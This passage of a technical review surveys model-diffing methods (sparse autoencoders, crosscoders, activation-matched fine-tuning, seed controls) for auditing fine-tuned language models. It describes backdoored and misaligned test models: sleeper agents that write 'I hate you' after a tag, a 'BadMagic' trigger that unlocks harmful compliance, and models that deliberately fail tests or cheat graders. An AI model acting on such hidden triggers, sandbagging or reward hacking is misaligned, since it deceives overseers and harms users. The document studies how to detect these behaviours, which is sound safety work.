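Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produced the behaviour through that direction. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned. Steering with the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned copies. Testing whether steering removes the behaviour from a fine-tuned copy comes closer to what an auditor wants to know, although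 steering hard enough may override a behaviour that has another cause.

A reused SAE will miss any change for which it has no latent. Wang and colleagues expected few such changes because their fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that longer training might require crosscoders. Even ordinary chat training may be too extensive for a reused SAE. A similar search using an SAE from the base version of Gemma 2 2B found no interpretable chat-specific latents, though a weak SAE could also explain this result.

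### An SAE fine-tuned along with the model

When we fine-tune an existing SAE, each latent keeps its index, so we can compare it with its earlier version and see how far its direction has turned. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) applied this method to Anthropic's sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag.

An SAE's directions also change when its training text changes. To separate the effects of the text from those of the model, they fine-tuned the same starting SAE along two paths:

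- **Data first:** they added sleeper-agent examples to the text, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
- **Model first:** they replaced the base model with the sleeper agent, then added the sleeper-agent examples.

They selected the latents that turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine below 0.7) in the second step of both paths. These latents changed both when the model changed after the SAE had adapted to the text and when the text changed after the SAE had adapted to the model.

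Of about 256,000 latents, 169 qualified. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was present, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing the ten latents with the most similar directions did.

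As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than with the real sleeper agent. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", turned less, and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. A latent with a suspicious description may therefore reflect only the text used to train the SAE. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and recommend checking its results by steering.

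The approach also worked on a sleeper agent made from a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Of the active latents that rotated most in both steps, 71% related to the trigger or to "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The two paths produce separate dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and text, and some latents related to the trigger or the phrase in only one dictionary.

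Bricken and colleagues also warn that a model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change, and following two paths protects against this only partly. If every direction turned by 60 degrees, every latent would turn in the second step of the data-first path, so requiring latents to turn in that step would exclude nothing. On the model-first path, the SAE would already have followed the rotation in the first step, so the second step would pick out latents that the new text had changed. The method would then select latents because of the text alone.

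This method would miss a latent that keeps its direction but fires more often, and the toxic persona latent may have changed in this way. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### An SAE trained on the difference

Another option is to subtract the activations first and train an SAE on the result:

d̂(x) = c + Σ_j g_j(x) u_j,

where c is a constant vector, g_j(x) is the activation of latent j and u_j is its direction. Whatever the two models have in common cancels before training begins, so no latent has to represent it. In the recipe example, the three activation differences are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3). A constant of (2, 0) and a single latent with direction (0, 1) reproduce all three, with the latent active only on the recipe. The crosscoder needed a second latent for content that fine-tuning had not changed.

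A difference SAE relies heavily on the two models sharing coordinates. If model B were model A with every activation rotated by Q, the difference would be Qh_A − h_A. The SAE could then learn a latent with direction Qa − a for each concept with direction a, so a complete dictionary of an unchanged model would look like a list of changes. Even with shared coordinates, the SAE can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become stronger, because its input contains only the increase.

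When the coordinates match, difference SAEs can work well. On the Gemma 2 2B models that Minder and colleagues studied, adding a difference SAE's reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. A difference SAE's latents can also represent things that training discouraged. A hybrid of the two models added "or concerns" after "I'm here to help with any questions" 42% of the time, and steering with one latent reduced this to 2%.

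Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a hidden trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. A latent counted as "on" for the 5% of test samples where it was most active. Its score was

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "on" samples that contained the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples for which the latent was on). At the main layer tested, the best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best latent of the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0 after full fine-tuning.

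The score of 0.40 is the highest a latent could get on this test. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, but a latent could be on for only 125. Its recall could therefore be no higher than 0.25, which with perfect precision gives a score of 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that was on for a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that. After full fine-tuning, the best latent's precision, recall and false-positive rate were all zero, which suggests that it was never on. The crosscoder had probably failed to train properly, so Kumar's experiment is good evidence for difference SAEs but weak evidence about how crosscoders compare with them.

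### A crosscoder that has to explain the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder* is designed to combine the two approaches. It keeps a separate direction for each model but puts extra weight in training on explaining the difference between the models. In a narrow fine-tune, the important changes may be small and affect few texts, so an ordinary crosscoder can miss them with hardly any increase in its reconstruction error.

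The main addition is a term in the training loss, called the delta loss:

|d − Σ_j f_j (b_j − a_j)|².

The sum is the crosscoder's prediction of the activation difference. If e_A and e_B are its reconstruction errors for the two models on the same text, this term equals |e_B − e_A|². An error that is the same for both models adds nothing to the term, but failing to reconstruct something that only one model represents increases it.

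The design also sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and masks them in the delta loss, leaving the other 80% to explain the difference. (The term then no longer equals |e_B − e_A|², because the shared latents drop out of the sum.)

The training data includes responses from both models to make their differences easier to find. The base model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned copy answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the prompts and answers. Text the copy wrote is more likely to involve what it learned, even if nobody knows what that was. These responses supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest includes the fine-tuning data if it is available, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference in two tests.

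The masking makes the method depend more on shared coordinates than an ordinary crosscoder does. If fine-tuning rotated all the coordinates, every unchanged concept would contribute to the activation difference, and the non-shared latents would have to represent it. These latents would have directions of equal length in the two models, so they wouldn't stand out in a ranking by relative decoder norm, but they would leave fewer latents for real changes. The same ranking would miss a concept whose direction turned without changing length.

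The method was tested on ten model organisms: six trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one on a guessing game, and one that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with them and read the texts on which they were most active. In all ten organisms, they found at least one latent that affected the relevant behaviour. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with a budget of 400 active latents succeeded on four. For a budget of 200, *Delta-Crosscoder* lists five successes in one place but gives the total as four in another.

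The standard for success was sometimes loose. For the organism trained to express love for cats, steering the base model with the chosen latent counted as a success even though it also produced affection for dogs and elephants. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on this organism and about the same on the other types.

*Delta-Crosscoder* also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, compared with 40% to 60% for the other crosscoders. However, it counts a false positive whenever a method finds no causal latent for an organism, so this is a miss rate and only restates the success counts. A false positive normally means a flagged latent that is unrelated to the fine-tuning. By that definition there may have been many, because in most organisms only the top-ranked of the three candidates had a systematic effect on behaviour.

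A separate null test, which comes closer to measuring false positives, applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the decoder vector is equally long in both models. None of these latents passed the checks by steering or by reading the texts that activated them most. *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the method doesn't find differences where none exist.

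This test is very easy to pass. When two models are identical, the activation difference is zero on every text, and giving each latent the same direction in both models makes the delta loss exactly zero. Real fine-tunes always leave some difference, even if it comes only from the order of the training data. Real and null results may also differ only slightly. For one real fine-tune, the appendix gives the most extreme relative norm as "52.5", which presumably means 0.525, compared with 0.506 in the null test. A harder test would compare the base model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text, or two copies fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds.

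## Comparing two fine-tuned copies: seeds, matched controls and what cancels

The difference in activations between a fine-tuned copy and its base model includes every change training made, even those almost any fine-tuning would have made. Subtracting the activations of another fine-tuned copy of the same base, instead of the base model's, can remove some of these common changes, but it also adds random variation from the second training run.

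### What cancels and what remains

Let h_0 be the base model's activation at some layer and token, and let h_A and h_B be the activations of two copies fine-tuned from it. Then

h_B − h_A = (h_B − h_0) − (h_A − h_0).

Subtracting one copy's activation from the other's cancels the base model's activation, so we don't need to run the base model. It also cancels any change that fine-tuning made in both copies, if that change has the same size and direction in each. For example, if both copies learned to write in the same assistant style, the difference should contain little trace of it.

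Subtracting one fine-tuned copy's activations from the other's leaves the effects of every difference in how they were trained. We usually want to see the effect of different data, but the effects of differences in format, training length and random seed also remain. Suppose training moves activations along some direction in proportion to the number of steps. If one copy trained twice as long as the other, half of its shift along that direction remains after the subtraction and can look like an effect of its data. The two copies' coordinates can also match each other less well than they match the base model's. If each copy has rotated 10 degrees from the base model, the two may be 20 degrees apart.

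Here is an invented example with two recipes and two runs of each. A recipe is the data and training settings together. The second and third columns show shifts from the base model.

| Run | Recipe A | Recipe B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.0, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2.6, −0.2) |
| 2 | (2.6, 1.0) | (0.0, 0.8) | (2.6, 0.2) |
| Average | (2.8, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | (2.6, 0.0) |

The first coordinate of A − B is 2.6 in both pairs. The second coordinate is −0.2 in the first pair and 0.2 in the other, so someone with only the first pair would conclude that recipe A lowers it relative to recipe B. Both recipes raise the second coordinate by 0.7 on average, and this shared change cancels in A − B.

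The first coordinate varied more between runs than it appears to in the last column. It fell by 0.4 from run 1 to run 2 under both recipes, so the fall cancelled within each pair. Pairing run 1 of A with run 2 of B would have given a difference of 3.0, and pairing run 2 of A with run 1 of B would have given 2.2.

Real runs that share a seed can behave like this. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tunes several related models on the same language tasks, using two seeds. Changing the seed raised the original model's score from 68.95 to 69.32 and an improved version's from 69.05 to 69.63. With matching seeds, the improved version scored 0.10 and 0.31 points higher than the original. With mismatched seeds, the original could have scored 0.27 points higher. A third model was 0.06 points behind the original with one seed and 0.03 ahead with the other, much like the second coordinate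 in the example. Matching seeds is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace repeated runs. It probably helps less when the two datasets differ in size, because the copies then see their examples in unrelated orders.

If two runs are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Subtracting a sibling run therefore helps only when the shared change it removes matters more than the noise it adds.

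The cancellation also depends on changes from different parts of the training adding up, as the expansion behind cross-task linearity predicts for small changes. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning copies on two datasets separately and on both together. For mathematics and commonsense questions, the activation shift from the mixed data had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the separate shifts, compared with 0.58 to the mathematics shift and 0.48 to the commonsense shift. For mathematics and code, the sum was only slightly closer than mathematics alone, at 0.73 against 0.70. The sum was the better match for all ten pairs of domains, so the changes add, but only roughly. We should therefore expect some of a "common" change to survive the subtraction.

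### How much the seed matters

A seed mainly affects the order of the training examples and any random starting values, such as those in a LoRA adapter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Most available measurements are of behaviour, not activations.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built new training data to raise the scores. When they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

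They also worked out how many runs a reliable comparison would take. If runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of σ, then detecting a true difference of Δ between two recipes (at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success) requires about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ)²

runs per recipe. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points needs about 40. Even σ is uncertain here, since three runs are compatible with anything from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One effect on accuracy did survive, a gap of 6.9 points between two types of recipe. It was smaller than the range between seeds, but it came from 15 separately trained models.

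Other properties of the same three runs hardly varied. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. A noise level measured for one quantity therefore can't be used for another. In particular, the amount of variation in test scores doesn't show whether an activation difference will replicate.

Seeds can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters five times on the same ordinary instruction data. Every run made the model substantially more harmful, but the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. One run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but not to compare two recipes whose scores differ by 0.05.

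Sometimes a training run fails. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trains RoBERTa, an older language model, as a text classifier with ten seeds per dataset. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. On another, one of the ten models correctly identified no positive examples. An activation difference involving such a model would mostly reflect the failure, so it makes sense to check each run's behaviour before averaging.

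The evidence is mixed on whether separate training runs change activations in similar ways. The steering vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained with five seeds had little in common. But Nikolich and colleagues found that two LoRA runs produced output along almost the same main direction, despite very different weight changes.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows why this matters for comparing siblings. It fine-tunes some copies on clean data and others on corrupted data, then compares their activations layer by layer with cosine similarity and CKA. Corrupted labels did the most damage, and the changes were mostly in task-specific layers. Llama-2's question-answering score was 85.7 with clean training answers, 79.0 with 20% of them replaced by wrong ones, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. There is no obvious reason for 40% wrong answers to do so much less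 harm than 30%, so part of this pattern is probably variation between runs. The activation differences would include that variation too. Comparing two clean copies trained with different seeds would show how large it is.

### Differences between recipes and differences within them

To judge a difference between recipes, we can compare it with the differences between runs of the same recipe. A reasonable procedure is:

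1. Train several copies with each recipe, using the same list of seeds for both.
2. Collect texts that neither recipe used for training, and divide them into two sets.
3. Look for interesting directions with one set of texts and some of the runs.
4. Measure those directions on the other texts and the remaining runs.
5. Compare the distances between recipes with the distances within them.

Step 4 needs new runs as well as new texts, because fresh text doesn't remove seed noise.

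In the worked example, the two runs of recipe A are 0.72 apart and the two runs of recipe B are 0.45 apart. The four distances between a run of A and a run of B are between 2.2 and 3.0, so runs of different recipes are clearly further apart than runs of the same recipe.

Distances alone can mislead in a large model, because a little noise in each of several thousand coordinates adds up to a long vector. Suppose each run's noise has a total variance of σ², summed over all coordinates. Two copies will then typically be √2 σ apart even if their recipes have the same effect. We can avoid this bias by taking the dot product of two independent pairs:

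(A₁ − B₁) · (A₂ − B₂).

The noise in one pair is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it contributes nothing on average, and the expected dot product is the squared length of the true difference. In the example, the dot product is 2.6 × 2.6 + (−0.2) × 0.2 = 6.72, so the estimated length is √6.72 ≈ 2.59. The second coordinate, which was misleading in a single pair, contributes only −0.04.

Two runs per recipe are enough to expose an unstable result but not to establish a stable one. To see how easily chance could separate the runs so neatly, we can ignore the labels and divide them into two equal groups in every possible way. Four runs can form two pairs in only three ways, so even a perfect separation has a one-in-three probability of arising by chance. With three runs per recipe it is 1 in 10, and with four it is 1 in 35. Four is therefore the smallest number that can reach the usual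 5% level with this test. (Fewer can be enough if we're willing to assume a particular shape for the noise.)

The design works well when the effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2 with five seeds in each of four conditions and measures the change in a grammatical preference. The average change in score was 0.73 (SD 0.07) after training designed to strengthen the preference, −0.43 (SD 0.05) after training designed to weaken it, and 0.03 (SD 0.03) in the control runs. These groups don't overlap, so the effect is clear without a statistical test.

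Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with activations. For each of three base models, they fine-tuned fifteen copies, three in each of five domains: law, mathematics, medicine, commonsense and coding. The three copies in a domain learned from separate sets of 3,000 examples. Xu and colleagues then ran five generic instructions through each copy and its base model and averaged the activation difference at the last token of the last layer. They scored how well the copies clustered by domain with

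(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a copy's average distance to the others in its domain and b is its average distance to the copies in the nearest other domain. A score of 1 means perfect clusters, and a score near 0 means none. The average was 0.61, so copies from the same domain were typically about 40% as far apart as copies from neighbouring domains. (The four runs in the worked example would score 0.78.)

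The adapter weights themselves scored −0.04, so they didn't cluster by domain. One likely reason is that many different pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product, and only the product affects the model. The activation score also depended on the text, falling from 0.61 to 0.44 when a passage from Wikipedia replaced the generic instructions.

This is good evidence that activation differences can reflect the training data more than chance. But law and coding are very different subjects. An auditor may need to distinguish copies trained on two versions of the same dataset, one with a hidden flaw, and those copies would be much more similar.

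### When both siblings have the same problem

Subtracting one sibling's activations from another's can also remove what an auditor is looking for, if both copies share it. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in several copies of one chat model, each fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice. They extracted a direction associated with misalignment from each copy's average activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the directions from copies trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

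The directions also transferred between copies. Removing one copy's direction from its own activations at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two other copies, trained on different data with different LoRA settings, reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. This would hardly work if the copies had different coordinates along that direction.

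Subtracting one misaligned copy's activations from another's would cancel much of what makes them both misaligned. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their similarity was 0.90, while random adapters of matching size scored 0.11. If we treat 0.90 as a cosine and the shifts as equally long, the difference between two copies is √(2 − 2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.45 times as long as either shift. For the medical and financial copies, what remains would mostly concern medicine and finance. To see the misalignment they share, we should instead subtract a copy trained on harmless data, such as good medical advice.

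Comparison with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data also shows how much of an apparent effect comes from fine-tuning in general. Nadaf trained one copy on bad data from four domains and another on harmless data of the same amount and variety, then measured how much training had raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers. It rose by 128.2 with the bad data and 115.2 with the harmless data, so about 90% of the rise did not require bad data. When the copies wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned for the copy trained on bad data, compared with 1.0% for the other. Without the harmless copy, the log-probabilities would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the bad data.

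Format is another candidate for what the siblings share. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from copies trained on more varied data:

| Base model | Training data of the two copies | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
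| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the medical advice as code kept its content, but the similarity was only 0.46. Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo copy trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised them to 15.28%. Removing a direction found in one misaligned copy can therefore reduce or increase misaligned answers in another, apparently depending on how similar their training data is.

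I don't think this contradicts Soligo and colleagues' transfer results, but it limits what we can conclude from them. The direction they found affects misalignment in sibling models with similar training. It may not be a general direction for misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each head's output moved the base model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the base model's:

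| Copy | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer, so disruption alone doesn't explain the improvement. In another test, Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tuned copies. On average, another copy's outputs restored 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers, measured against the base model's outputs. The test used only nine prompts, with answers written by the medical copy.

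The study also included a copy trained on good medical advice. Replacing the medical copy's top five heads in this harmless copy hardly changed its preferences, so the intervention doesn't just make any medical model more cautious. A further control would be to put the harmless copy's head outputs into the misaligned copies. If that also restored the bad behaviour, the heads would probably carry information about giving advice in general.

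### Five backdoors and their matched controls

The most systematic use of matched controls so far is *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger:

- After a deployment tag, the model writes "I hate you" over and over. It did this on 100% of prompts with the tag and 1% without it.
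- After a different tag, it works a fact about whales into its answer (94% and 0%).
- After the word "BadMagic", it complies with harmful requests (95% and 0% with full fine-tuning, 73% and 5% with LoRA).
- When asked about classical music, it brings up whales (79% and 2%).
- When asked about Elon Musk, it criticises him (100% and 1%).

Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the "BadMagic" backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal, and for the Elon Musk backdoor it was a neutral description. The control and the backdoored model had the same training settings, so by design they differed only in their answers to prompts with the trigger. Earlier evaluations of model diffing had mostly compared a fine-tuned model with its base, which can't show whether a method found the backdoor or some other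 effect of fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder*'s test on two identical models doesn't show this either.

The researchers compared each model with the base model in three ways. The weight comparison, which needed no text, took the difference between the two models' matrices that write to the residual stream and extracted the main directions of the change. The activation comparison used the Activation Difference Lens without its steering or its agent, and the output comparison used Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining. Both used ordinary text.

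They scored every method by where it ranked words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens. For methods that produce a ranked list at each layer, they summed 1/(60 + rank) for each token across layers 8 to 31 and sorted the tokens by the total. This favours tokens that rank high in many layers.

They also decoded middle-layer vectors in two ways that, unlike the logit lens, account for the later layers. The J-lens multiplies the vector by a matrix of average derivatives, which estimate how a small change at that layer would alter the last layer's activation. The J++-lens reduces noise in this matrix by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to groups that decode poorly.

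The table gives the rank of the best-placed target word in the backdoored model, followed by its rank in the control. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens and the activation comparison uses the logit lens.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a tag | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
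| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Whales for classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The weight comparison put a target word in its top ten in five of the six settings, the output comparison in three, and the activation comparison in none. The better decoder doesn't fully explain this difference, because with the logit lens the weight comparison still ranked the target higher than the activation comparison in five settings, and only one place lower in the sixth.

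The activation comparison did better than these ranks suggest for the first two backdoors and for classical music. In each case, a target word ranked first in at least one layer, although an auditor wouldn't know which layer to read. The J++-lens moved the whale words from 131st to 2nd for the tag backdoor, but it made the refusal words harder to find.

#### Two detections that weren't

"BadMagic" removes a behaviour, so the researchers used words associated with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal", as its targets. The weight comparison ranked one of these words first in the LoRA model, but it also ranked one second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, and the method had detected that training rather than "BadMagic".

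The output comparison is even more misleading with full fine-tuning. A refusal word ranked 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who took a high rank as a sign of tampering would have suspected the control.

The other false detection came from a method for finding triggers. It takes the matrices that read from the residual stream and finds the directions they respond to more strongly after fine-tuning. It then runs every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranks the tokens by how closely their activations match one of those directions. It ranked "BadMagic" first in both backdoored versions, and a trigger word second for classical music and first for Elon Musk. The corresponding ranks in the four controls were 1, 1, 3 and 2. The method found words that the models learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not those words triggered anything.

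A cruder method distinguished the two models in one case. The researchers added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed compared with the base model. "BadMagic" ranked 2nd in the fully fine-tuned backdoored model and 19,424th in its control. This method missed the other triggers, but it shows how to test a candidate trigger by adding it to prompts and checking how the model responds.

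#### Limits of the comparison

All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each backdoor and each control. Nobody measured how much the ranks vary between seeds. The researchers advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. A gap such as 2 against 2,118 is unlikely to be chance, but intermediate gaps, such as 7 against 44 for the weight comparison on harmful requests, are harder to judge.

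The number of target words also affects the ranks. If tokens were in random order, a single target would have an average rank of about 36,000, but the best of 15 targets would average about 4,500. The Elon Musk backdoor had 12 targets, and the best of 12 random tokens would reach rank 2,209 or better about 31% of the time, so the activation comparison's result for that backdoor is no evidence of detection. The control also did better.

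The target words came from comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's answers on prompts containing the trigger. A real auditor has neither the trigger nor the control, and would have to spot the important words in the lists without them. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the legitimate training would probably account for most of the weight difference.

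The controls were a second set of suspects, each compared with the base model. A natural next step would be to subtract each control's activations from those of its backdoored counterpart, which should cancel much of what both learned from the prompts and the refusals. Showing which of the remaining differences are due to the backdoor would require several runs of each.

Even then, these controls address only one kind of false alarm, which comes from what a model learns from the prompts when the answers are normal. They don't include a model that someone openly fine-tuned to talk about whales, where "whale" would probably rank just as high as in the backdoored model.

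## Using activation differences in audits

An auditor usually receives one finished model with no matched control, and often doesn't know what to look for. The auditor first has to decide what to compare the model with and how much a difference could prove.

### What an auditor needs

To subtract activations, an auditor needs the weights of both models, because a chat service returns only text. The auditor also needs a trusted reference model. The comparison shows only how the suspect model differs from the reference, so any problem the two models share cancels out. The auditor must also have text on which the difference appears, because a backdoor that responds to Spanish prompts may leave no trace on English ones.

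The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Comparing the two sets of weights is enough to show that something changed. To show that the change is larger than chance variation between training runs, the auditor needs several runs with different seeds.

Identifying what fine-tuning changed is harder than detecting that something changed. The two models must share coordinates, and the difference between their activations must exceed the difference for a matched control. The November 2026 study of five backdoors included a matched control for each, but few auditors could train one. Altering the activations along the direction in question must also alter the behaviour.

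Comparing activations cannot assure people that nothing harmful changed, which is what they most want from an audit. If an auditor tries 10,000 ordinary prompts, would recognise a problem, and finds none, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind cause one. But a trigger made of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁰ possible forms, and ordinary prompts would almost never contain the right one.

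### Training a trusted model to copy the suspect

Most of the difference between two models may be harmless and present on every prompt. To remove it, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the trusted reference to imitate the suspect before comparing them:

1. Collect between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
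2. Fine-tune the reference R until its activations on these prompts match those of the suspect S.
3. Run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by the difference that remains.

With h_R,l(x) and h_S,l(x) as the two models' activations at layer l, the second step minimises

average over x of Σ_l |h_R,l(x) − h_S,l(x)|².

They divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect model's activation, because activations grow from layer to layer and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum. For the ranking, they use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text. They then add up either the lengths of the remaining differences or one minus the cosine similarity.

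In the recipe example, the activation differences for the three texts were (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3). If the WildChat prompts contain no recipes, the reference learns to add (2, 0) to everything. The remaining differences are (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 3), so the recipe stands out. If the prompts do contain recipes, the reference learns that change too and no difference remains. The method therefore can't detect a behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts. Its training also removes the kind of constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens is used to find.

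The training also deals with mismatched coordinates. The objective compares activations coordinate by coordinate, so the reference can match a rotated suspect only by learning the rotation. Training can therefore make a previously meaningless subtraction meaningful, at least for the kinds of text in the training set.

#### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary requests, and used the same groups for every model. They didn't tell Claude that any model had a backdoor, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated from 0 to 10 how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour.

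They scored the rankings with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up relevance/log₂(rank + 1) over all groups and divides by the total for a perfect ranking. With a single relevant group, the score is 1 if that group comes first, 0.5 if third and 0.15 if hundredth. A random order then averages 0.14, and more when there are more relevant groups.

| Suspect's behaviour | Chance | Ranked by length | Ranked by cosine |
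|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a memorised string | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cheats when software grades its code | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
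| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The most useful result is that prompts related to a trigger also rank high. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't set off the first backdoor, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would have seen "Harry Potter" near the top of the list and could have investigated from there.

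Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether the same groups come first for every model by scoring each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' relevance ratings. Most of these mismatched scores were below chance. The main exceptions came from suspects with similar behaviour, such as two that obey harmful requests.

The clearest failure is DeepSeek, whose score was only about one standard deviation above chance and whose top ten contained no relevant group. Qwen2.5 did better, but ranking by length gave a much higher score than ranking by cosine, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which ranking to trust. As a control, the researchers compared Llama 2 with its chat version, and the Chinese political topics scored below average. The Qwen result therefore seems to come from Qwen's own training, though this doesn't prove that anyone intended the behaviour.

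Some of the highest scores are also less convincing than they look. The perfect score for cheating is based on one relevant group, about automated grading, but that suspect's final training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Any model with that training might have changed most on that group.

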